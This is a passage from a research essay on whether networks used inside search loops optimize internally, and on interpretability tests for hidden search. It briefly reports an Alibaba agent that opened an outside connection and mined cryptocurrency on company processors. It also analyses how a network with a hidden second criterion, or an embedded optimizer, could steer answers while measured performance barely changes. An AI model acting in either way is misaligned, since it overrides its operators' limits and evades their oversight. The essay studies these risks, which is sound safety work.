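$$w_k(p) = k(1-p)^{k-1}$$

With ten attempts, the multiplier is about 0.02 for a problem that the model solves half the time. The loop already solves that problem 99.9% of the time, so a better single attempt would barely improve the result. For a problem that the model solves 5% of the time, the multiplier is 6.3. The loop therefore reduces the training pressure on the network for problems the loop handles well and increases it for problems the loop often misses, which may be the ones where internal search would help most.

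Single-attempt accuracy can fall under such training. The multiplier is never negative, so training never directly pushes the model to get worse at any problem. But the model uses the same weights for every problem, so an update that helps with one can hurt another. Barakat and colleagues proved that if the rarely solved problems conflict with the rest in this way, emphasizing them more can raise the success rate over $k$ attempts while lowering it for a single attempt. They illustrated the effect with language models on mathematics and coding problems.

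### How much the network takes over from the loop

In *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*, Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020) studied the different uses of search in MuZero separately. MuZero is a relative of AlphaZero that learns a model of its environment. They tested it on eight tasks, including video games, simulated robot control, Sokoban and Go on a small board. In the table, 0% is the score of a random policy and 100% is that of the full system.

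| Where the system used tree search | Median score |
|---|---|
| Nowhere (one-step look-ahead for training targets) | 46.7% |
| Computing training targets | 68.5% |
| Choosing moves during training | 66.7% |
| Both of these | 90.3% |
| Both of these, and choosing moves after training | 100% |

After training with search, the network playing alone scored about 90% as high as the full system. The loop gain is less than 10 points, but using the same search in training had added almost 44, so the loop gain understates the loop's importance here. Search after training still mattered a lot in Go and in Acrobot, where the system has to swing a jointed pendulum upright.

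Hamrick and colleagues also found that searching only two steps ahead during training was enough to produce a reasonably strong policy, even in Sokoban and Go. The network can apparently improve a great deal by training on many rounds of targets, each only slightly better than its current policy. Such targets may make some algorithms easier for training to find, much as mixing short and long problems did for path-finding.

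Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, measured how training and search trade off in Hex. Jones trained about 200 AlphaZero-style networks of different sizes, saved copies throughout training, and varied the search from 1 to 512 nodes. On a 9-by-9 board, a tenfold increase in training computation could make up for about a fifteenfold cut in computation during play, down to a search of a single node. If that rate held throughout, about 200 times the training computation would make up for cutting the search from 512 nodes to one.

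The exchange rate measures how much extra training produces the same playing strength as more computation during play, but not what that training builds. The training could add patterns that the network recognises, improve its judgement of positions, or develop a search inside the forward pass, and the rating would be the same in each case. Jones was surprised that the two kinds of computation were so close in value, and suggests this is because computation during play has to improve only one decision, while training has to improve decisions over the whole range of positions. That explanation works equally well whether the network learns heuristics or search.

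### The Hierarchical Reasoning Model

The Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), from the Singapore company Sapient, is a small network that solves the coloured-grid puzzles of the ARC-AGI-1 benchmark. It repeatedly feeds its working answer back into itself, up to 16 times, and a learned signal determines when it stops. Like the Sokoban network's thinking steps, this outer loop only reruns the network.

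ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* (2025) found that accuracy rose by 13 percentage points when the maximum number of passes increased from one to two, which allowed one refinement. ARC Prize changed this limit in training as well as at inference, so the models it compared had different weights, and the gain may not come only from iteration at inference.

A second experiment separated the effect of training with extra passes from the effect of using them at run time. ARC Prize compared a model trained with up to 16 passes but run with only one against a model trained and run with one. The first scored more than 15 points higher. Extra passes at run time made less difference. The Tiny Recursive Model, HRM's successor, behaves similarly. According to *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (2025), one trained version solved 38.25% of puzzles after its first step and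 40.5% after its last.

HRM's training method probably explains much of this. *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?* (2026) describes how training compares the answer after every round with the correct one, and how each comparison adjusts the weights based only on that round's computation. Training therefore rewards each round for answering correctly straight away, not for leaving a good starting point for a later round.

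Better answers in one pass still don't imply a search in that pass. When HRM answers a puzzle, it receives one input grid and a code that identifies the puzzle, but not the example grids, so it must have learned the transformation for that code in training. ARC Prize compares this to using gradient descent to write a program into the weights. The search for the rule therefore happens in training, though the forward pass may still do some searching to apply it.

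### Absorbing an answer without its steps

A network that learns to reproduce the result of a long procedure may use a different method. Tsilivis, Joshi and colleagues (2026) studied this with counters in *Learning through Internalization*. The network reads a sequence of numbers and must give the remainder of their sum after division by $n$, as a clock does with hours when $n$ is 12. A step-by-step solution adds one number at a time and writes down each new remainder.

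Transformers learned this easily when the training data included every intermediate remainder, but failed when it included only the final one. Tsilivis and colleagues then trained networks on the full steps and gradually removed them. Many of these networks eventually gave the right answer immediately for sequences of up to 25 numbers.

The networks didn't seem to carry out the old steps one layer at a time. Some succeeded with a single layer, and for a fixed number of parameters, wide networks did better than deep ones. Tsilivis and colleagues think the networks learned shortcuts that process many numbers in parallel. Counters with a prime $n$ were the hardest to absorb. Networks failed more often with 11 and 13 than with 14, 15 and 16, possibly because a remainder for 15 can be built from the remainders for 3 and 5, while 11 and 13 can't be split this way.

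The shortcuts were less reliable than the original procedure. Networks that used them often became less accurate when the test sequences had unusual totals, while networks that wrote out their steps were hardly affected. With 25 numbers drawn evenly from 0 to 6, about 95% of totals lie between 55 and 95. A network could do well on such sequences by learning the remainders for those totals, without learning a rule that works for every total.

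Tsilivis and colleagues also proved that absorbing steps can make a problem learnable when it is computationally hard to learn from final answers alone. The problem is to tell whether an input has an odd number of ones in a hidden set of positions. A simplified one-layer transformer first learns to write out running answers, then to do without them, and ends up correct on every input. Tsilivis and colleagues describe AlphaGo Zero's training as a similar process, with tree search as the slow procedure. The search may therefore have helped the network learn skills that direct training would have missed. But counting doesn't involve comparing candidates, so these experiments can't show whether a network that absorbs a tree search learns to search or learns shortcuts.

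### How far the odds move

The networks studied most closely fit the pressure argument to some extent. The clearest internal planner is the Sokoban network, which was trained with no search program around it. The evidence for search inside Leela's network, which was trained on search targets, is weaker. But the Sokoban network is also recurrent, as the architecture argument would predict for an internal planner, and two networks are too few to separate the explanations. A better test would be to train the same network with and without a loop and look for search inside both.

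For now, the argument that a loop reduces the training pressure to optimize internally should lower the odds of internal optimization only modestly, and only for networks whose training rewarded the loop's final result. It doesn't apply if the loop was added after training. In AlphaZero-style training, the loop may increase the pressure because the network has to predict the search's results, although learned shortcuts might be enough for that. The network's architecture is a somewhat better reason to doubt that a single pass contains a long search.

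Neither argument depends on the size of the loop gain. In an AlphaZero-style system, a large gain could mean that the network has absorbed little of its search so far, which would be slight evidence against internal search. It could also mean that the search budget is large or the game is hard. The network's training is therefore better evidence about internal search than the size of the gain.

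## If the network contributes little, does it follow that it is not optimizing?

A network can contribute little and still be optimizing, but step 2 of the inference treats a low contribution as a sign of little optimization. To test that step on its own, suppose the full four-cell comparison showed that the network adds almost nothing to the loop's score.

### Contribution and mechanism

Contribution and internal optimization can occur in any combination:

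| | Does not optimize internally | Optimizes internally |
|---|---|---|
| Contributes much | A network that has memorised a chess opening book | A bisection network that runs nine of the ten steps |
| Contributes little | A network that gives every legal move the same probability | A network that tests 100 candidate codes with an unreliable check |

An opening book is a table of good moves for the early positions of a chess game, worked out beforehand by players and programs. A network that has memorised one is very useful to a search that has one second per move, because the search has no time to rediscover decades of opening theory. But the network only looks up a stored move, without comparing it with others. The bisection network contributes as much, and it does so by testing one candidate after another. If the standard of accuracy is strict enough, a loop that runs only the last step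 always fails without the network.

Step 2 holds only if the bottom-right cell is nearly empty. A low contribution is evidence against one kind of optimizer, a network that searches well for answers that meet the loop's own objective, does so on problems that are common in the test, and outputs what it finds. Such a network would usually raise the score, unless the loop could find the same answers without it. But a network that lacks any one of these features can still be optimizing while adding little to the score.

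### Four ways to optimize and add little

A network may contribute little because it searches badly. Suppose one of 100 codes is right and the network checks all of them during its forward pass. Its check accepts the right code 60% of the time and each wrong code 40% of the time. The network then outputs one of the accepted codes at random, which is right 1.5% of the time, compared with 1% for a random guess. A loop that tries 20 codes succeeds 20% of the time alone and 20.4% of the time if it starts with the network's answer. The network checked all 100 codes but added only 0.4 percentage points, while a network that was always right would have added 80.

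A later layer may also override a good result before it reaches the output, as happened in Leela's forgotten chess puzzles.

The network may search only on inputs that are rare in the test set. If it searches on one problem in 1,000, the search can add at most 0.1 points to the average score, even if it solves all of those problems and they could not be solved any other way. A test of 1,000 randomly chosen problems has about a 37% chance of containing none of them. The average score would then accurately reflect the network's usual behaviour but provide no evidence about whether it sometimes searches.

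Finally, the network may optimize something other than the loop's objective. It can then search well on every input and output exactly what it finds without changing the measured score.

### A proposer with a second criterion

A hypothetical system picks routes for delivery vans. Each delivery has 100 possible routes, and the loop's objective is on-time arrival. The network calculates how much each route would earn one road company in tolls, which has no connection with punctuality, and lists the routes from highest toll to lowest. The loop goes down the list and returns the first route that gets the van there on time.

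The network's top route is no more likely to be on time than a random one, so it scores the same as a random proposer without the loop. With the loop, both always succeed. The loop gain is therefore identical for the two proposers, and the network's measured contribution is zero. The difference appears only in the tolls, where rank 1 is the most expensive route:

| Routes that arrive on time | Score without loop (either proposer) | Score with loop (either proposer) | Average toll rank, random order | Average toll rank, network's order |
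|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 100% | 50.5 | 50.5 |
| 5 | 5% | 100% | 50.5 | 16.8 |
| 20 | 20% | 100% | 50.5 | 4.8 |
| 50 | 50% | 100% | 50.5 | 2.0 |

If only one route is on time, the loop has to return it, and the network's preference has no effect. If 20 routes are on time, they tie on the loop's objective, and the network's order decides which of them the van takes. On average, the van takes about the fifth most expensive of the 100 routes. A tie among $k$ candidates leaves up to $\log_2 k$ bits of choice to the proposer, or about 4.3 bits for 20 routes. Such ties are common when the objective is to pass a set of tests, because very different programs can pass them all.

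The loop could remove this effect by choosing at random among the routes that arrive on time, but not if the network submitted only a shortlist. Suppose the loop receives just the ten routes with the highest tolls and picks the fastest. The chosen route will be as fast, on average, as the fastest of ten random ones. But even if there are no ties, its average toll rank will be 5.5, because the loop could choose only from expensive routes.

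### What LawZero claims for Scientist AI

LawZero, the nonprofit that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio founded to build Scientist AI, worries about something close to a hidden second criterion. Its paper *Goals Without Authors* distinguishes explicit agency, which engineers build into a visible loop that keeps a model acting until a task is done, from implicit agency, which is goal-directed behaviour that nobody designed. LawZero traces implicit agency to pre-training, in which a language model learns to imitate people who write in pursuit of goals, and to reinforcement learning, which then rewards the model for getting results.

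One of LawZero's examples is an Alibaba agent that opened a connection out of the company's network and used the company's processors to mine cryptocurrency. Its designers hadn't intended this. But agents run their models many times in a loop, so we can't tell from the incident how much of the planning took place in any single forward pass.

LawZero bases its case that the network has no drives of its own on how it intends to train the network, not on the network's contribution being small.

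Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *The Scientist AI*, describe a system whose main parts are an *estimator*, which gives the probability that a statement is true, and a *generator*, which proposes hypotheses and explanations for the estimator to assess. They claim that the system can be highly intelligent without being able to hold or pursue goals. They use "goal" to mean a preference for one outcome in the world over another, all else being equal. Having goals in this sense is narrower than internal optimization, since an estimator could search for the most accurate probability without having a preference about what happens as a result.

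One of the two main grounds for the claim is *contextualization*, which rewrites the training data to separate facts from things people have said. For example, the Sun does not revolve around the Earth, but Ptolemy did write that it does. The estimator is trained on the fact that he wrote this and has to estimate whether he was right. Training therefore gives it less incentive to imitate the people in its data, including their goals.

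The other ground is *consequence invariance*, which means no part of the training signal depends on what the estimator's answers bring about. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example of a Brazil footballer who has to predict the team's result and can make an accurate forecast by predicting a loss and then playing badly. Training that rewarded forecasts for coming true after their release could teach a network to do the same. LawZero instead plans to train on a fixed set of past data, and to ask what would happen *if* the estimator gave a particular answer. Fornasiere and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to ensure the estimator answers such hypothetical questions accurately.

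Sometimes several forecasts would each come true if released, a tie like the one between the delivery routes. Fornasiere and colleagues suggest choosing the least committal forecast about the future. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) goes further and requires explicit, audited rules for every such choice, so that the network's own preferences can't determine the outcome.

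The generator is more like the network that produces a shortlist. Fornasiere and colleagues argue that the generator doesn't have to be neutral, because the neutral estimator checks its proposals. This works if the estimator's probabilities are consistent. Suppose the question is whether a bridge will close tomorrow, and the generator proposes considering whether there will be a storm. If the estimator puts the chance of a storm at 50%, and the chance of closure at 30% with a storm and 10% without, the answer is 20%. A consistent estimator would also reach 20% if the generator had instead proposed considering whether inspectors will find a crack. An inconsistent one might reach 40%, and the generator could then influence the answer by choosing which event to consider. Bengio and colleagues accept that a trained network will never be perfectly consistent, though their training would penalise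 inconsistency.

Much of the design is still a plan. Bengio and colleagues specify what contextualization must achieve but don't provide a finished algorithm for it. In September 2026, Canada and Germany announced up to 300 million Canadian dollars in funding for the next phase, according to LawZero (2026).

### Are agentic predictors rare?

Training might produce a goal by accident even if it never rewards one. Bengio (2025) argues in *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* that this is very unlikely because agentic predictors are a tiny share of all possible predictors. In Bengio's Go example, about one move in 100 is good enough against a reasonable opponent, and a player has to find about 100 such moves in a row, so a random policy would succeed with probability $0.01^{100}$, or $10^{-200}$. A predictor that manipulated people into giving it more power would likewise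 need a long series of well-chosen answers. The share of predictors that would achieve a goal shrinks as the goal gets harder.

However, the rarity of agentic predictors isn't enough to show that training won't find one. Winning Go policies are just as rare by this calculation, and AlphaGo Zero's training found one because it rewarded winning. Accurate predictors are also extremely rare among random networks, and LawZero's training is meant to find one. Bengio's argument therefore also depends on consequence invariance. Training must not push the network towards agentic predictors, and they must be rare among predictors of similar accuracy.

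Bengio and colleagues turn this into a theorem. They consider a Predictor, their name for the estimator, behind a guardrail that withholds any answer the Predictor itself expects to raise the risk of a specified harm too much. A *dangerous* Predictor is one that would still raise that risk above a set limit, which usually means underestimating harm again and again. At any point in training,

$$\Pr(\text{dangerous}) \le C_{\text{bad}} \times R_{\text{shell}}$$

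$R_{\text{shell}}$ is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group when randomly initialised Predictors are grouped by their training loss, which measures how far their answers are from the ideal ones. $C_{\text{bad}}$ is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share within a group. The proof is short, and the difficult part is showing that the two numbers are small.

For $R_{\text{shell}}$, they give the example of a mental-health chatbot that would have to get 100 harmful replies past the guardrail with each of 100 users. If 1% of Predictors made any given error, and the errors were independent, only one Predictor in $10^{20{,}000}$ would make all 10,000. They present this as an illustration, and their theorem doesn't assume independence.

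But the errors could easily be connected. A single learned rule, such as giving a low estimate of harm in a certain kind of conversation, could produce all 10,000 of them. If one random network in a trillion contained that rule, the share would be at least $10^{-12}$, vastly larger than the calculation that assumes independent errors gives. Internal search would connect the errors in the same way, because the network can use one search procedure in every situation. Bengio and colleagues recognise part of this problem, noting that dangerous Predictors could be much more common if harmful errors lie in directions where networks can vary widely without changing their loss.

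The other factor, $C_{\text{bad}}$, is also hard to estimate, and Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can compute either factor directly in practice. The theorem requires only that $C_{\text{bad}}$ be finite, but the bound is useful only if it is much smaller than $1/R_{\text{shell}}$. Bengio and colleagues expect it to be small because consequence-invariant training contains no signal that points towards dangerous Predictors, so any concentration on them would have to be accidental. This is a good reason to expect less pressure towards harmful goals than in ordinary reinforcement learning, but a weaker reason to expect none, because training for accuracy on hard questions might favour a general search procedure, which might need only a small change to serve another goal.

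They also consider a Predictor with an optimizer in its weights that gives coherent explanations while steering the answers that matter for safety. This combines two of the four ways a network can optimize but contribute little, because the optimizer has its own objective and acts on only a few inputs. They require safety-related questions to carry at least a fixed share of the training weight, because errors on a few inputs could otherwise have almost no effect on average accuracy. The optimizer would then have to incur a higher loss or influence fewer answers. The theorem applies whether or not a Predictor optimizes internally, because it counts only the harm that the Predictor's answers would cause.

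LawZero's case therefore doesn't depend on any loop gain. Suppose that averaging over the generator's hypotheses made the Predictor's answers far more accurate than those from a single forward pass. The single pass's errors could be scattered at random or all favour the same outcome. The gain would be the same in both cases, and it would provide no estimate of $R_{\text{shell}}$ or $C_{\text{bad}}$.

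## What evidence would show that the network does little optimizing?

Evidence that a network does little optimizing has to concern what happens inside its forward pass. Researchers can get it by changing the network's activations or by proving a limit on what its architecture can compute. A large gain from explicit iteration is weak evidence. Failing to find search inside the network is often weak evidence too, because current methods can miss it.

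### How far a loop gain moves the odds

Suppose a large loop gain has probability 0.9 if the network does not optimize internally and 0.7 if it does. Someone who starts at even odds and learns that the gain is large should raise the probability that the network does not optimize to

$$\frac{0.5\times 0.9}{0.5\times 0.9+0.5\times 0.7}=0.5625$$

or about 56%. Someone who starts at 10% should move to 12.5%. The strength of the evidence depends on the ratio of the two probabilities, here about 1.3. Nine independent results of this strength would take even odds past 90%. But nine loop gains measured on one network are not independent, because a single cause, such as a hard set of problems, can make all of them large.

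The ratio is larger when an optimizing network would rarely leave room for a large gain. If it did so only 10% of the time, the ratio would be 9, and a 50% probability that the network does little optimizing would rise to 90%. The ratio could be this high if the loop is short, its objective matches that of the suspected internal search, and the problems are ones that search could finish. If a network compared hundreds of candidates in its forward pass and output the best, a loop that checked ten more should add little. By contrast, a loop that runs 100,000 searches per move will improve almost any chess network, so a large gain is about equally likely whether or not the network is optimizing. The ratio can even fall below one. The Sokoban network, for example, gained more from extra thinking time as its internal planning developed.

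The figures 0.9 and 0.7 are illustrative. Researchers could estimate real ones by building many networks whose workings they know, some with a solver in their layers and some without, and recording how often explicit iteration produces a large gain for each kind.

### Four cells at equal cost

A complete four-cell comparison is better evidence than the loop gain, but it is the weakest of the better tests. Each version of the system should get the same amount of computation. A random proposal takes almost no computation, while a network's proposal requires a forward pass, so the loop with random proposals should use the time saved for extra search.

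Counting the time it takes to run the network can change the result. A loop that tries 85 of 100 codes succeeds 85% of the time alone and about 88% of the time if it starts with the network's guess. If running the network takes as long as trying three codes, the loop could try 88 codes instead and succeed 88% of the time without the network.

If a network doesn't improve the loop's results at any search budget, even a very small one, it probably isn't both searching well for answers that meet the loop's objective and outputting the ones it finds. It could still be searching badly, searching for something else, or finding good answers that a later layer discards.

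### A shallow substitute

A stricter test replaces the network with something that can do little search of its own, such as a lookup table or a network with one or two layers. The experimenter trains the substitute until it scores as well as the original when both run without the loop, then puts it into the same loop. The experimenter then compares the two systems' final scores, which problems they solve, and how quickly they improve with more search. Tree search makes the test demanding because it runs the substitute on many positions that would never arise in a sensible game. A substitute that has only stored good answers for ordinary positions should do badly on these.

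If the substitute does just as well, the results do not require internal search, but the original may still search. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) discuss this problem in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, which aims to measure how long a computation a model can do between one readable output and the next. They note that a giant table of inputs and outputs can reproduce any such computation in few steps, but consider it unreasonable to conclude that the model does no sophisticated reasoning.

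*An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) builds on that measure. It accepts a simpler computation as a substitute for a model only if the differences are immaterial, such as changes in rounding. A shallower model that merely matches the original's benchmark scores does not qualify.

If the substitute does much worse inside the loop, the original has some ability that the substitute lacks. That ability could be search or better judgement of unusual positions.

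### Problems with no stored answer

Another test uses new problems that a search would solve but stored answers would not. Xu and colleagues designed their star-shaped graphs for this purpose, and they left out graphs with only two nodes on each branch, because there the answer is directly connected to the target and a model can find it by looking up a single connection.

A network that scores no better than guessing on such problems is probably not searching successfully, but it may still complete most of a search. Xu and colleagues tested fine-tuned language models on branches one step longer than the models could handle. Accuracy fell to the level of guessing, yet most wrong answers were nodes on the correct branch. The models had apparently traced the path back from the target and stopped before reaching the first node.

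A network can also fail on new problems because its evaluations of positions do not carry over to them, as may happen in Chess960. Experimenters should therefore run the explicit loop on the same problems, using the same network's evaluations. If the loop also fails, the evaluations may be at fault, and the test provides little evidence about internal search.

### Reading the intermediate layers

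Experimenters can use the logit lens to look for candidates that appear in the middle of a forward pass and then drop out. If the network does not compare candidates, one might expect the final answer to take the lead early and strengthen from layer to layer.

Leela's network behaves differently. In one puzzle described in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, where a knight sacrifice leads to mate in two, the network first ranks queen moves highest, then greedy captures. By layer 9 it ranks checks highest, and at layer 12 a quiet rook move. The knight sacrifice ranks first only in the final output. Across many positions, the ranking of moves in the early and middle layers barely correlates with the final ranking.

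This pattern could come from a search that tries candidates and rejects them, or from a series of increasingly sophisticated rules of thumb, each overriding the one before. A steady rise in one answer would not rule out search, because the logit lens shows only what the output stage can read. A network could compare candidates in another internal format and convert only the winner into a readable move.

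### Changing a suspected candidate

Interventions are stronger evidence because they test whether the network uses a candidate or an evaluation, as well as whether it contains one. If a network compares two lines of play, lowering its internal estimate of one should make it more likely to choose the other. If thorough testing finds that such changes never alter the choice, but changes to simple features of the current position do, that supports the claim that the network does little optimizing.

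*Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) sets out criteria for deciding whether a model is planning. The method is to find features in the model's activations that push towards a word it will write later, and then alter those features. A case counts as planning if both the later word and the words leading up to it change. By these criteria, Google's small model Gemma-2-2B improvises when it completes a rhyming task. Earlier research had found clear evidence that Claude planned on the same task, so success at rhyming does not show which method a model uses. The criteria left some cases undecided.

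Interventions can miss things too. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) studied language models that write the second line of a rhyming couplet. Probes could predict the second line's rhyming word from the activations at the line break, before the model had written any of that line, and the signal was stronger in larger models.

Ma and Rui tested whether the models used this information by replacing the activations at the line break with those from a couplet with a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, the second line then ended with the new rhyme up to 63% of the time. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, the replacement had almost no effect, because those models still took the rhyme from the last word of the first line.

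They then looked for the attention heads responsible in Gemma-3-27B. Replacing the output of any single head had no measurable effect, and neither did replacing the three heads that attended most strongly to the rhyme word. Replacing the top five together produced the new rhyme 46% of the time. Someone who had tested only one head at a time would have concluded that no head mattered. (Carrying a rhyme forward is planning in a weak sense, and does not require the model to compare candidates.)

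### Upper bounds from depth and width

The strongest evidence would be a proof that the architecture limits how much the network can optimize, because it could cover every input and would not depend on guessing how the network represents candidates. The simplest such proof counts operations. A network that performs 10 billion operations in a forward pass cannot evaluate more than 10,000 candidates if each evaluation takes a million operations. But a rough evaluation may take far fewer operations, which would raise that limit.

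Brown-Cohen and colleagues bound the length of a computation instead of its size. Length is the number of basic operations in the longest chain in a forward pass, where each operation takes at most two inputs. Under widely believed conjectures, computations with very short chains cannot solve a general class of planning problems, so limiting the chain's length should limit planning. Their upper bound for Gemma 3 27B is 11,662 operations.

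A limit this high rules out very little. If one step of the bisection method took ten operations, more than 1,000 steps would fit within the limit. Depth also barely limits how many candidates a network can compare in parallel. Picking the best of 1,000 scored candidates takes only ten rounds of pairwise comparisons.

Other researchers count reasoning steps instead of basic operations, with similar results. *Limit Analysis for Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning Tasks with Information Propagation Rules* finds that a wide enough transformer with $L$ layers can take between $2^{L-1}-1$ and $(3^{L-1}-1)/2$ steps in one pass. For eight layers, that is 127 to 1,093 steps. Xu and colleagues' eight-layer transformer learned to take only three steps, although on a different task.

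*Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (Ma and Sojoudi, 2026) explains how a few layers can look so far ahead. In their construction, the network stores, for each node in a graph, which other nodes lie within a certain distance. Each further layer combines these records and doubles the distance. A network with $k \ge 3$ layers can therefore look $1+2^{k-3}$ steps ahead, or 4,097 steps with 15 layers.

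Width then becomes the tighter limit. Ma and Sojoudi's basic design uses at least four dimensions per node, so a network 768 dimensions wide, like Leela's, could represent at most 192 nodes. Other designs could store a graph more compactly. Leela's task is also harder, because their network is given the whole graph as input, while a chess network has to work out future positions itself.

Some results rule out search. Ma and Sojoudi prove that a one-layer transformer cannot choose even the next step of a standard graph search correctly on every graph unless its size (heads times width times numerical precision) grows with the square of the number of nodes. A two-layer transformer can be much smaller. A small one-layer network might still choose correctly on most graphs.

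*Ceiling of a Task* (2026) proves limits on what any transformer can do without a written chain of thought, regardless of its training. On problems that need more consecutive steps as the input grows, accuracy falls to a baseline once the input is too long for the network's depth. This could support the claim that the network does little optimizing on long problems, but it doesn't settle whether the same is true of short ones.

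Real networks may fall far below their theoretical limits. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) gives a limit of 89 planning steps for a 32-layer transformer on a small block-stacking puzzle, but models managed at most 1.4 to 1.8 in practice. The derivation assumes that planning must proceed one step at a time, and Ma and Sojoudi's doubling method shows that some kinds of look-ahead don't have to. Performance about fifty times below the limit is a reason to expect little planning in practice, but this evidence comes from measurements, so it has the same limitations as other tests on particular problems.

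These limits also depend on the architecture. Sheffield and colleagues find that their measure of depth has grown slowly across open-weight models and mostly follows the number of layers. Designs that pass unreadable internal states from one token to the next could greatly increase this depth.

### Why finding nothing proves little

A probe that fails to find future moves does not show that the network doesn't represent them. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that low accuracy can mean either that the information is absent or that the probe is too simple to extract it. Most probes are linear, so they only add up activations with fixed weights. *Excess Separability* (2026) therefore treats a negative result as evidence only that a linear probe cannot read the property at the chosen place in the network. The information may be in another layer, at another token, or in a more complicated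 combination of activations.

Ablations can also fail because, when researchers remove part of a language model, other parts sometimes make up for the loss, which is called *self-repair*. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found that when they removed one attention layer, another compensated. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) found self-repair after removing single attention heads from models of several families and sizes. It was usually incomplete and varied greatly from prompt to prompt. Sometimes it overcorrected, so the model did better without the head.

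A well-studied case in GPT-2 small shows how misleading a small effect from removing components can be. Given a sentence in which Mary and John go to a store and John gives a drink to someone, the model should continue with "Mary". Three attention heads help to write that name. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the correct name normally leads the wrong one by a margin of 2.57, and that removing all three heads changes the margin by only 0.28 because eight backup heads compensate. Removing the backups as well does 1.9 times as much damage as the heads' individual effects would suggest.

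If a network had backup components for its search, removing the main search components would barely change its answers. The backup would also look useless while the main components worked. Gong and colleagues prove that measuring individual components in the intact model cannot always distinguish an idle backup from an irrelevant component.

One way to find backup components is to remove the main components first and then look for others whose removal has begun to matter more. This method scored 0.94 at identifying the known backups in GPT-2 small, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The best method that left the model intact scored 0.67. But the method requires a known set of main components, which someone who has found no search in the network does not have.

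Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, dispute the idea that backups switch on. They propose that some components always oppose a signal, and oppose it less when it weakens. To test this, they varied the strength of a signal that helps a model judge whether statements are true, instead of only deleting it. Of the 81 components the signal could reach, 68 responded roughly in proportion to its strength, as their explanation predicts. On either account, a deletion can understate what a component does. Varying the strength of a suspected signal would give more information than removing it.

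Even a perfect detector of search would only support a claim about the kind of input tested. If it detected no search in 3,000 randomly drawn inputs, one could be 95% confident that search occurs on fewer than one in 1,000 inputs of that kind, but the rate could be much higher for other kinds. For example, Leela's look-ahead seems much less common in random positions than in selected puzzles, so a study of random positions alone might have missed it.

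### Signs of search without search

A method can also make the opposite error and find signs of search where there is none. *Excess Separability* points out that a sufficiently flexible probe can recover anything computable from the input, which in chess includes good future moves. Researchers therefore compare a probe with one trained on random labels, or on an untrained copy of the network, as Jenner and colleagues did with Leela.

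Other tools, such as sparse autoencoders, need the same check. Sparse autoencoders break a network's activations into features, and automated methods score how interpretable each feature is. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) found that features from transformers with random weights can score about as well as features from trained ones. A list of features with plausible names, such as "threatens checkmate", would therefore be poor evidence that a network evaluates future positions.

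An ablation can also hurt performance simply by disturbing the network. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) controls for this in an image-recognition model by comparing the removal of a block with disturbances of equal size that are unrelated to what the block computed. If both hurt performance equally, the ablation would provide no evidence about the block's particular function.

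Heuristics can give the same answers as a search. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) warns that accuracy alone cannot distinguish heuristics from search when shortcuts exist. Sceptics raise the same objection to the evidence of look-ahead in Leela.

### Visible search that does not drive the choice

Language models that reason in writing may not avoid these difficulties. Anyone can read the moves they consider, but a model may write out a search without basing its choice on it. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning*. They used four-in-a-row, in which two players try to line up four pieces on a board of four rows and nine columns. They collected 9,696 reasoning traces from 14 models and used GPT-5 to turn each into a tree of the moves the model considered.

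They then asked which way of using the tree best predicted the model's move. A full search would evaluate the positions at the ends of the branches and work backwards, assuming that each side plays its best move. A myopic rule would score each candidate move only by the position immediately after it. The myopic rule predicted the moves better for every model they analysed. When only one of the two was right, it was the myopic rule 1,236 times and the full search 512 times. Earlier studies of people playing the same game had found that full search predicted their moves better.

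This comparison depends on the researchers' own formula for judging positions, so they also edited the traces of three models. They deleted selected paragraphs, let each model choose a move again, and recorded how often its choice changed.

| Text deleted from the trace | How often the move changed |
|---|---|
| The final decision | 0.0–2.1% |
| The final decision and all analysis of the chosen move | 32.0–60.2% |
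| The same, but keeping paragraphs on the chosen move's immediate consequences | 2.5–4.5% |
| The same, but also keeping the deeper analysis | 2.1–3.7% |

The written analysis of the chosen move matters, but nearly all of its effect comes from the shallow part. Restoring the deeper analysis made little further difference.

The experiment does not rule out that the deeper analysis mattered earlier. A paragraph about a move's immediate consequences can include a conclusion that the model reached by looking further ahead, and the deletion would leave that conclusion in place. The experiment also does not rule out that the model redoes some of the deleted look-ahead in its forward passes, much as a backup head takes over from a deleted one.

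Even if the models are as myopic as they appear, they may still be optimizing. A player that picks the best of several moves by their immediate results is comparing candidates against an objective, though it looks only one move ahead. These models also spread the comparison over many forward passes, so the study does not show how much of it happens in any single pass. It does show that the amount of search in a trace, or in the log of an explicit loop, can be a poor guide to the search that determines the answer.

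### A claim precise enough to test

"The network does little optimizing" is too vague for any of these tests to confirm. A testable claim has to name an objective, a set of inputs, a definition of optimizing and a bound. For a chess network, it might read:

> On random positions from 2026 Lichess blitz games, fewer than 1% of this network's forward passes compare two or more lines of play that extend beyond the opponent's next move, favour the line with the better chance of winning, and let that comparison affect the policy.

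The network does little optimizing for winning the game if it compares lines of play in at most 1% of forward passes on ordinary blitz positions, not puzzles or composed problems. The comparison must affect the policy, so moves that a probe can read but the network never uses do not count. An experimenter could test for such a comparison by changing the network's internal estimate of one line and seeing whether probability shifts to the first move of another.

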